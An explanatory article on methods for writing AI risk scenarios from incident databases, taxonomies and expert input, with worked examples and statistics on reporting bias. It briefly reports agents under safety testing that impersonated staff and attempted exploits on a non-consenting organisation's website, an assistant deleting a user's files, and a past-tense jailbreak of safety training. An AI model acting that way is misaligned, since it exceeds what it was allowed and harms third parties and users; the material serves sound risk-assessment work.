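# Generating AI risk scenarios from incident data, literature and expert judgement: methods and pitfalls

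## What a risk scenario is and how a set of scenarios is made

A risk scenario describes a possible sequence of events that starts from a source of danger and ends in a specific harm. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written such scenarios in their safety work, and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the practice. A company about to release a model needs scenarios of what could happen, and so does a hospital thinking of buying one. The people who write these scenarios also decide, knowingly or not, what the assessment will leave out.

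### Three questions, in order

The most widely used definition of risk in this field comes from two consultants who worked on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst answers by filling in a table. Each row holds a triplet, in which s is a scenario, p its probability and x a measure of the damage it does, and the risk is the whole table:

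R = { (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) }, i = 1, 2, …, N

They preferred a curve to the common shorthand "probability times consequence", because the shorthand equates a rare catastrophe with frequent minor damage. To draw the curve, an analyst sorts the rows by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst row. The running total at each row is the chance of that much damage or more.

The second and third columns depend on the first, since nobody can estimate the probability of a scenario that hasn't been described. Leaving out the row for one severe scenario lowers the curve at every level of damage up to that scenario's own, because the probabilities are added up starting from the worst outcome. An analyst who forgets a catastrophe therefore also understates the chance of "moderate damage or worse".

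### Hazard, scenario and harm

A risk scenario is a sequence of events that leads from a hazard, which is a source of possible harm, to the harm itself. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft medication orders, and the assistant treats any body weight without a unit as kilograms. This is a hazard, though it may injure nobody for years. One night a nurse enters a child's weight as 44, meaning pounds. The assistant calculates a painkiller dose for a child of 44 kilograms instead of 20, so the dose is 2.2 times the correct one. The ordering software has an alarm for excessive doses, but it does not sound because the hospital has set it to adult limits. No pharmacist is on duty. The nurse gives the drug, and the child stops breathing and suffers brain damage, which is the harm in this scenario.

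Kaplan and Garrick used the ocean to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is always a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner because of the liner's safeguards. In the hospital example, the safeguards are the alarm and the pharmacist. International standards use "hazard" only for things with an inherent potential to do harm, and "risk source" for a wider class that includes poor data or unclear authority over decisions, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A looser use of "hazard" that covers both is more convenient for writing scenarios, since either kind can start the sequence.

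*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists what a scenario must contain: the initiating hazard, the conditions that have to be in place, the intermediate events in causal order (including human actions), the points where a safeguard may hold or fail, and the final harm. These elements matter because analysts estimate probability along the same chain. To estimate the probability of the overdose, an analyst has to ask how often a weight arrives without its unit, how often the assistant then misreads it, how often the alarm misses the resulting dose, and how often a nurse gives it, with each answer conditional on the step before. An analyst who had only the phrase "dosing error" would not know which frequencies to estimate.

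A capability score, such as 95 per cent on a medical examination, is not a measure of risk. Touzet and colleagues class such scores as inputs to a risk model, and Ziosi and colleagues likewise hold that capability tests cannot express risk by themselves. Many AI companies' safety frameworks still concentrate on capabilities and pay less attention to the setting in which people use the model. There is evidence that a model can score well on tests and still be unsafe in use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. It also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test results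 still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

A risk category is broader than a scenario. "Unsafe medical advice", for example, is a heading in a taxonomy (an ordered list of kinds of risk) and has no first or last event. The difference is one of degree, though. Kaplan and Garrick admitted that their own scenarios were really categories, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. In practice, a category can serve as a scenario if one probability and one rough measure of damage can represent everything in it. "Unsafe medical advice" fails this test because it covers both a child's opioid overdose and a slightly low dose of a vitamin. Kaplan and Garrick also wanted the categories to be mutually exclusive, so that no event falls into two of them.

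### Plausible and likely

A candidate scenario is one that has been written down but not yet chosen for assessment. It has to be plausible, meaning that it could happen given what is known, but it need not be likely. The scenario in which the unlabelled weight slips through is plausible whether that might happen once a month or once in fifty years.

Scenario planners distinguish scenarios from forecasts. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that generates scenarios automatically, and treats every scenario in a set as equally plausible. One of its sets starts from the state of the world on 1 January 2021. It includes a war between Iran and Israel, two countries that did exchange strikes in 2024 and 2025, and a war between Iran and Ukraine, which had not happened by the start of 2026. The war between Iran and Ukraine is not an error under this method, because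 the set was not meant as a forecast.

Safety engineers tend to be stricter. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst-case scenario, which is the most damaging one that is physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst credible scenario, which is the most damaging one that people consider plausible or reasonably believable. Calling a scenario "reasonably believable" probably involves some judgement of likelihood, and what people find believable depends on what they know. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox, and so would have said that reaching in for the post was not risky. This dependence on knowledge is a good reason to record the grounds for judging a scenario implausible.

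Low likelihood is a poor reason to drop a scenario from planning. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue this for advanced AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They want planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those for which nobody has prepared. They compare this with defence planning, where even people who think a conflict over Taiwan is improbable make full plans for it.

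### What makes a good set

Scenario planning prepares an organisation for several possible futures without predicting which will happen. It became prominent through the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the criteria that developed around the practice and illustrate them with a simplified version of Shell's exercise, in which the open questions are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether war breaks out.

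Besides being plausible, each scenario should be internally consistent, meaning that all its parts could be true at the same time. A scenario in which a cartel enforces an embargo after it has collapsed is inconsistent. Each scenario should also be relevant to the decision at hand. A war that doesn't affect the importing country's ability to buy oil is of little use to Shell. Each should be challenging, meaning that it contradicts what the organisation expects. Finally, the set as a whole should be differentiated, with scenarios that differ in structure and aren't just variations on one base case. Ten versions of the child's overdose, each with a different drug, would not meet this last criterion.

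These criteria suit exploration, where a set of scenarios doesn't have to cover everything. A planning workshop usually ends with three to five narratives, which can be enough to make managers think about a future they had ignored.

A set of scenarios used to estimate total risk must aim for high coverage, where coverage is the share of the relevant ways to harm that the set contains. British nuclear regulation, according to figures given by Ziosi and colleagues, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. To compare a plant with such a limit, an analyst has to add up the contributions of all the scenarios, and any missing scenario is counted as zero. Full coverage is possible only in the simplest cases. With six countries, recording only whether each of the 15 pairs is at war already gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768,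 possible end states, without distinguishing how each came about. The program of Abdelwahed and colleagues returned eight stories, but it was restricted to those that had at most five events and met its criteria. Since nobody can list all the ways to harm, analysts can only estimate coverage indirectly.

The two purposes conflict most over whether a scenario must be challenging. The same program discards every story that ends as the organisation expected. That is sensible before a strategy meeting, but it would be a serious fault in an estimate of total risk, because it would exclude routine failures, which may well account for much of the harm. A team that has not decided which kind of set it wants is likely to produce one that serves neither purpose.

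### From raw material to assessment

Analysts usually begin by gathering material from published research and from incident databases, which are public collections of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They can also examine the system itself, for instance with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Specialists can supply further ideas, sometimes through the Delphi method, in which they answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the answers and revise their own.

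The team uses this material to write candidate scenarios, then checks for ways harm could occur that no candidate describes. It then screens the candidates, choosing which to assess, because careful estimation takes time and a long list soon exceeds the budget. The team then assesses the likelihood and severity of the scenarios it chose. In practice, a later step can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, someone estimating the overdose may discover that the alarm uses adult limits for every drug, which leads the team to write new candidates. Some developers have a formal reason to follow this process because they signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for modelling systemic risks.

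A scenario can be missing from the final table because nobody wrote it down, or because somebody did and the team did not choose it. The table looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A team can keep rejected candidates in a risk register, a running record of the risks it has identified. Ziosi and colleagues want such registers to document the assumptions, the methods and the changes over time, which would let a later reader reconsider the decision. Better screening cannot recover a scenario that nobody wrote down, so the team needs other sources or other people to find it.

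Kaplan and Garrick addressed the problem of scenarios missing from the list in response to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear plants. The critics argued that a finite analysis cannot cover an infinite list of possible accidents, and that the scenarios to fear were "those you haven't thought of". Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism of the method but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the same criticism would apply to any alternative. They proposed adding a row, N+1, for all "other" scenarios. They argued that there is evidence about its probability, because no such scenario has happened yet; if one had, it would already be on the list. The extra row has become common, according to TU Delft's teaching text *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*.

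The strength of that evidence depends on how long the record is. If unlisted accidents happen at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). A hundred years without one almost rule out a rate of one accident a year, but a single year does not, because at that rate about 37 per cent of years would have no accident anyway. For AI systems that developers replace or update every few months, the record is short, and it counts only if somebody would have noticed and reported an accident. A hospital also cannot install an alarm against the "other" row, and it is hard to say what belongs in that row's damage column. The reasoning does not apply to candidates that the team rejected, since a rejected scenario may already have happened somewhere. The risk from everything that nobody wrote down or assessed can be called residual risk, though safety standards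 also use that term for the risk that remains after safeguards.

### Why AI makes the task harder

Each step is harder for AI than for reactors, partly because AI has so little history to work from. Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remain limited for most AI risks. This is true even of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail, where individual cases are well documented.

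AI systems also change faster than incident records do. By the same account, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour in the year before February 2026, and they have grown much longer since. An incident from two years ago may involve a kind of system nobody would deploy now, while the newest systems have hardly any recorded incidents. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because they may adopt rules that do not work if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

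Testing before release misses some risks. Researchers got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, a weakness that few people would have thought to list in advance. General-purpose models are also used in hospitals, banks and schools that their developers may know little about. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many harms appear only after others have built the model into their own products. In the overdose example, the hospital staff know that the ward records weights in pounds, and the developer may know how the model treats a number without a unit, so the scenario is hard to write until they talk to each other.

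## Scenarios drawn from records of AI incidents

An analyst looking for candidate scenarios can start with the incident databases. Scenarios drawn from them are the easiest to defend because the events have already happened. However, the entries are an unrepresentative sample of what goes wrong, because most come from news reports and one of the main databases depends heavily on a few volunteers.

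### The three main databases

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so that the whole industry can learn from them. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors review it before it appears. They accept reports of any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Under this wide definition, they added an entry in November 2026 for an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, that hit a stone wall on its first day of service without injuring anyone.

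*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database in mid-2026. Contributors had submitted 5,866 reports, mostly news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. By mid-November the newest entry was numbered 1828, though the numbering is not an exact count.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that seven submitters accounted for more than 70 per cent of the incidents published in the database by May 2024. One of the seven was "Anonymous", so the true number of people was probably larger. The database's coverage therefore depends a good deal on what a small group reads, and The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times supplied more reports than any other outlets. The editors' own projects also affect which incidents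 are recorded. Atherton (2026), who writes the database's regular round-ups, noted that the 148 entries from May to July 2026 included a concentrated batch from Kosovo. A reader who mapped those entries might wrongly suspect a surge in AI incidents there.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It uses software rather than volunteers to gather clusters of news articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and everything else. An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The OECD uses "hazard" differently from safety engineers, to mean an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

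Automation makes the monitor by far the largest of the three. According to the OECD, it held about 17,991 entries at the end of September 2026; some six weeks later it held about 18,935. Many of these entries aren't events. The hazards listed for one day in November 2026 included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. Such items may well be useful to a scenario writer, but they shouldn't be included in a count of things that went wrong. The software also processes news in four-day windows, so an article published a week after an accident can be recorded as a second accident.

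Anyone can submit entries to the third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and reviewers check them. In May 2024 it held 905 entries, nearly half of which concerned only the United States. The AI Incident Database held 657 at the time. Because AIAAIC also covers controversies, some of its entries are not clearly incidents. One records that Adobe trained its image generator on competitors' images, and Agarwal and Nene note that whether this is an incident depends on the definition.

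### From one incident to several scenarios

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of incidents involving children, uses the case as a worked example. The case can also illustrate how to turn an incident record into a scenario.

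The analyst first extracts four elements from the record: the system, the trigger, the safeguard that failed or was missing, and the harm. The analyst then generalises each element so that the scenario covers more than the original incident. Finally, the analyst changes one element at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Element | In the record | Generalised | One possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
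| System | A weapons detector in a school | A detector whose alarm brings a forceful response | A theft detector in a shop summons the guards |
| Trigger | A bag of chips looks like a gun | A harmless object or act resembles a dangerous one | A pupil plants a toy gun on a classmate |
| Failed safeguard | Nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded | The check between alarm and response is missing or useless | A guard must confirm each alarm, but after months of false ones approves them all |
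| Harm | Police handcuff a student | The response hurts or wrongs somebody who posed no threat | Pupils rushing out of the building injure one another |

How far to generalise is a matter of judgement. "An AI system makes a mistake in a school" is too broad for a scenario, since it covers both a wrong mark in an exam and a police shooting. A scenario can sensibly be broadened as long as one safeguard would still break every chain of events it covers. In this case that safeguard is a competent person who looks at the image before anyone calls the police.

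Changing one element of an incident at a time keeps the list of candidate scenarios short. With five alternatives for each of the four elements, single changes give 20 new candidates, while all possible combinations give 1,295. Each candidate's plausibility is also easier to defend because it stays close to something that happened. A scenario that changes all four elements may still be plausible, but the incident record gives it little support.

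The most valuable change is often to suppose that a safeguard failed when in fact it held. People tend to overlook these safeguards because incident records describe what went wrong. In the Baltimore case, the police handcuffed the student but did not shoot. Suppose instead that an officer who expects a gun sees the student reach into a pocket, and fires. This one change turns a wrongful detention into a death, and a school board deciding whether to buy the detector would surely want to consider that scenario.

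Near misses are a good source of what-if questions. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed the case of William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, whose AI assistant deleted a year's worth of lecture notes during a routine editing task. The files were recoverable. An analyst who asks what would have happened without a spare copy has a scenario that applies to any office that lets an AI assistant edit its shared folders. Analysts can also start from a planned use and search for past incidents that resemble it. The AI Incident Database published a case study of this approach in August 2026.

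Thousands of records are too many to treat individually in this way, so the analyst has to group them first. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted more than 12,000 recorded instances of AI use in cyberattacks into representative types of attack, then identified the steps in each type that demand the most resources from attackers. Those steps deserve the closest attention, because an attack takes far fewer resources if AI performs them. The types can only be as complete as the records, and Mengesha and colleagues observe that attackers do not announce themselves and that failed attacks mostly go unreported.

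Incident records can also become test cases. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents for conversations in which a chatbot had embarrassed or damaged the organisation that deployed it. They kept the 68 for which they had all or most of the conversation's text. They wrote a corrected version of each and ran ten moderation systems on both versions to see which of the original failures a filter would have caught. They found a significant gap in what the systems caught. The method tests a safeguard unusually directly, but it works only for the small minority of incidents whose full text has been published.

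### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Most harms from AI are never recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into an incident database as a funnel with six filters. One of their examples of a harm that could easily be filtered out is a credit-scoring model, used in a country where English is not the main language, that gives lower scores to everyone who lives in certain postcodes.

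A harm must pass six filters before it enters an incident database. The first is detection. An applicant turned down by a bank's AI system sees one refusal, and only somebody who can compare thousands of decisions can see the pattern. The second is attribution, because the victims may blame the bank's policy or their own finances and never learn that an AI system was involved. The third is recording. Somebody has to write the harm down, and the record has to be kept after the bank replaces the model. The fourth is disclosure. The record must reach a person who is willing to report it, though the bank has good reason to keep quiet. The fifth is capture. A database has to pick up the report, which is less likely if the only article appeared in a local newspaper in another language. The last is scope, since editors who look for distinct events may decide that a slow pattern of refusals doesn't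 fit their definition.

When a chatbot in the United States produces a shocking answer, the incident easily passes all six. The answer goes viral, people know that an AI system wrote it, screenshots preserve it, and the company issues a public statement.

Because a harm has to pass every filter, the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an acute harm passes each filter with a probability of 0.9 and a diffuse harm with a probability of 0.3, given that it passed the one before. If each harm occurs 10,000 times, the expected numbers of records are:

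acute: 10,000 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5,314

diffuse: 10,000 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 7

The two harms are equally common, but someone who compared only the counts would think the acute harm was more than 700 times as common. Improving a single filter would close little of this gap. If better monitoring raised the chance of detecting the diffuse harm from 0.3 to 0.9, the database would gain about 15 records, for a total of 22. The bias can also affect experts who use the database, because vivid cases come to mind more easily when they judge what is likely.

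Laws that require companies to report incidents could increase the number of incidents recorded, but so far they add little to the public record. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities have no mandate to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious kinds of incident, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

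### What two large studies found

Researchers have analysed large numbers of reports from incident databases to see which harms and failures recur. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automatically curated and defines incidents more broadly. For each incident, two researchers recorded who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every contributing failure. Where a report did not settle whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

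The way people used the system contributed to 301 of the 499 incidents, and in 198 of them the use was malicious. Hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, contributed to only 56. The most common specific harms were impersonation or identity theft (108 cases) and political manipulation (95). Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. A team that writes only scenarios in which a system's answer harms the user who asked the question would therefore miss most of the incidents that newspapers report.

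Li and colleagues also identified a harm that they had not found in earlier taxonomies, in which synthetic material overwhelms the people who have to sort through it. They found 26 incidents of this general kind. For example, several magazines received so many AI-written submissions that their editors closed the online portals. This is a good reason to read incident reports even when a thorough list of risks already exists.

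Jiao and colleagues applied a similar method to children in October 2026. They assembled 1,331 incidents in which a minor plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, the source that Li and colleagues had rejected. Two members of the team coded each incident for one harm to the individual, one harm to the wider population and one primary failure. Before resolving disagreements, the team measured the coders' agreement on a sample of 150 incidents, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The coders scored 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the team treats its findings about failures as provisional.

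Harms to dignity and identity were the largest group, with 475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualised depictions of minors and 131 sexual exploitation. Psychological harms followed with 409 incidents, and physical harms accounted for 85. The primary failure in 779 incidents (59 per cent) was in how people deployed, governed or relied on the system. In another 297 it was misuse, and in 196 (15 per cent) it was a technical failure of the model.

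Both studies suggest that the model itself is seldom the main cause. Le Jeune and colleagues, who also drew on the AI Incident Database, found nearly the opposite, attributing 76 per cent of their incidents to flaws in the model and only 15 per cent to deliberate abuse. The difference probably comes from the rules for inclusion, since they accepted only text conversations in which an AI system's misbehaviour had harmed its deployer. That rule excludes deepfakes, where the system typically does what a malicious user wants. Anyone who uses such percentages to decide where to look for scenarios should first check which incidents the researchers excluded.

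Some harms are hard to find in either study. Li and colleagues expect the databases to miss harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of human creativity, because the databases define an incident as a single event. They also suspect that people hide much of their unsanctioned use of AI at work, and that developers don't disclose problems they find before release. Jiao and colleagues note that all their incidents came through journalists, litigants, regulators or companies, and that none is a child's own account.

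Several types of harm in the codebook of Jiao and colleagues have no incidents, including desensitisation and stigmatisation. Such harms rarely produce a datable event. Coders could also assign only one individual harm to each incident, so these harms could go unrecorded when an incident involved a more dramatic one. The lack of incidents therefore does not show that children are unaffected, and is not enough reason to drop these harms as candidates for scenarios.

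### Why a rising count is hard to read

Counts of AI incidents have risen quickly. Booth (2026), in *TIME*, reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had overtaken the whole of 2024 by October. It is tempting to conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous, but the count is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that get recorded

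Exposure is the amount of use or contact that could lead to harm. Suppose use triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report a failure. The number of reported incidents then triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though the technology has become safer to use.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, tries to account for exposure by comparing an index of incidents with an index of use. The incident index combines database entries, lawsuits and moderation figures from two AI companies. The usage index combines counts of users and messages, computation, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index grew 3.77-fold and the usage index 19.26-fold, so incidents relative to use fell by about 80 per cent. The decline persisted in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one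 or two of the data series.

This is decent evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but weaker evidence that AI has become safer per use, because the calculation doesn't account for changes in the share of incidents that get reported. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine and less newsworthy, which alone would lower the ratio of recorded incidents to use. Their incident index also combines actual harms with attempts that the companies blocked.

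Mengesha and colleagues propose a more careful procedure, which begins by narrowing the question to a form they call SORT, for subject at risk, opportunity for harm, risk event and timeframe. Every question follows the template "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. The analyst estimates exposure and harm separately for two successive periods.

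In their main case, they estimated how many conversations per year American users have with chatbots in which they seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They could find no public source for either number, so they combined partial ones. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this rate to all American chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. From other OpenAI figures, they inferred that about 60 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, about 20 per cent in August and September, and about 8 per cent after that.

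| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesirable response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

Bad responses rose by two thirds, an extra 1.6 million conversations, even though the average ChatGPT conversation became much safer. Mengesha and colleagues label this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed while the harm per exposure falls. The label is uncertain, however. When the team allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, "mitigating" received a weight of 58.6 per cent and "escalating" 9.8 per cent, while the remaining 31.6 per cent allowed no classification. The assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT is a particular weakness, because teenagers,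 who feature in most of the best-known deaths, are drawn to companion chatbots designed to agree with them.

The same case shows how little one could have learned from the raw counts. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. A language model estimated that the entries represented two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The increase came almost entirely from two entries that each summarised many cases. In the OECD's monitor, the team found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed summaries and duplicates. Under-reporting does not account for the whole gap between a handful of entries and millions of conversations, since most of those conversations presumably led to no injury that anyone could have reported.

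The procedure still requires the reporting bias to stay roughly constant from one period to the next, so that it cancels out in the comparison. It also requires some estimate of exposure. The team found no good enough estimate for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, so it declined to classify the trend in either.

SORT questions also help scenario writers find variations on a scenario. A search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help will return few exact matches but many partial ones, such as adults in the same situation or teenagers who survived. Each partial match is a variation that has already occurred, so the analyst doesn't have to argue that it is plausible.

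### From a record to a claim about risk

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a harm is possible. An AI weapons detector has already led armed police to go after a student with a snack, so a school considering buying such a system cannot rule out that harm. The documentation must be good because the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, and an allegation may be wrong.

How much a record reveals about the cause of the harm depends on who investigated the incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports, and accepts the criticism that media reports generally lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same mistake. The database's editors have tried to fill the gap with statements from the companies involved, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have one. The paper contrasts this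 with the first pedestrian death in a crash with an autonomous vehicle, which regulators investigated. One researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from their published reports. For most entries, the analyst has to guess which safeguard failed, and should label this as a guess in the scenario.

After removing duplicates and false reports, an analyst can treat the number of entries in the database as a lower limit on the number of harms, as Mengesha and colleagues do. The true number could be twice as high or a million times as high, and the database has no information to determine which. To estimate a base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened in the past, the analyst needs a measure of exposure and an estimate of under-reporting from other sources.

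Incident records help least with harms that have no precedent. In late October 2026, the company Trajectory Labs was running safety tests on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some of the agents impersonated staff and attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that had not agreed to take part. The event is now recorded as incident 1828, and anyone can generalise it and vary its elements to write new scenarios. An analyst working only from the entries of 2021 could hardly have written a scenario like this, because no agents were capable of it at the time.

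## Scenarios drawn from published research and risk taxonomies

Researchers often describe a harm years before anyone reports a case of it, so published work can supply candidate scenarios that no incident database contains. Dozens of teams have published lists of AI risks, but the lists overlap, divide the subject differently and use words such as "privacy" inconsistently. To combine them, someone has to search for the lists, decide which to include, extract the risks, sort them under common headings (known as coding) and merge the duplicates. A harm can be lost at any of these steps.

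*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of risks taken from published classifications, which it calls frameworks. A team based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland started it in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 frameworks and has enlarged it three times since (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The December 2025 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and was still the latest version listed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in August 2026.

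### From a search to a database

In April 2024 the team searched a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for English-language records that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Two reviewers screened the results with software that learns from each acceptance or rejection and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. They planned to stop once 50 records in a row were irrelevant and some other conditions held. As a check, the team had named four key papers that the search ought to find. Three turned up, but the fourth was still several thousand places down the queue, which they noticed only because they already knew the paper existed. They attributed this to a bug, and when they switched to a different learning model, the paper appeared within two records.

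The team also followed references and citations, and asked the included documents' authors what was missing. People still recommend documents, but only nine of the 78 proposed between March and December 2025 met the inclusion criteria.

Under those rules, the team included only documents whose main purpose is to classify AI risks across several sectors and places. It rejected papers on one sector, one kind of risk or one product, as well as theses, book chapters and anything not in English. The rules would exclude a detailed paper on how radiology software misses tumours, though a hospital might learn more from it than from any of the 74 frameworks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that people with a narrow interest also use specialised taxonomies.

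Five members of the team copied the risks into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and page numbers. To classify the risks, they started with the headings in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. One researcher tried these on 100 entries and found that many didn't fit, chiefly those about system failures, security holes and weak governance. The researcher added headings for these, classified another 100 entries, revised the headings again and then classified the remaining 577.

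The team did not merge duplicates. Two entries that describe the same harm stay separate, and only their shared heading connects them.

### Two ways of sorting the same risks

Slattery and colleagues built two classifications, because some frameworks classify causes and others classify outcomes. The causal classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after release. Ambiguous cases go under "other". The most common combination is a person deliberately doing harm with a released system (18 per cent of entries), followed by unintended harm caused by a released AI system (14 per cent). Only 13 per cent of entries clearly concern the period before release, and the team warns that this may lead people to overlook dangers from development itself.

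The domain classification sorts risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team coded 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87 per cent) this way. The percentage for each subdomain is the share of the 74 frameworks that mention it.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%); exposure to toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) |
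| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy (56%); security vulnerabilities and attacks (34%) |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information (37%); polluted information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality (16%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (37%) |
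| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%); loss of human agency and autonomy (34%) |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits (41%); inequality and declining job quality (44%); devaluation of human effort (32%); competitive dynamics (21%); governance failure (27%); environmental harm (38%) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones (49%); dangerous capabilities (26%); lack of capability or robustness (56%); lack of transparency (30%); AI welfare and rights (3%); multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact (7%) |

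The average framework mentions eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentions 20. A company that bases its risk assessment on one published framework will probably start with about a third of the subdomains. Slattery and colleagues recommend using all 24 as a checklist in design reviews.

### From a heading to a scenario

A checklist of headings still contains no scenarios. The heading "Compromise of privacy", for example, covers both AI systems that leak personal data and systems that correctly infer private facts. The two invented scenarios below both belong under this heading.

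A clinic trains an AI assistant on ten years of patient letters without removing the names, then puts it on the clinic's website. The model memorises several letters about rare conditions. A man asks about one of these conditions, and the answer reproduces most of a letter about his colleague. He mentions her condition at work, and her manager quietly passes her over for promotion.

A woman moves to another city to escape a violent former partner. He gives a chatbot two years of her public posts and asks which neighbourhood she lives in. The provider's filter blocks requests for home addresses but not for neighbourhoods, so the chatbot works it out from a photograph of a tram stop and a complaint about a closed swimming pool. He waits at the tram stop and attacks her.

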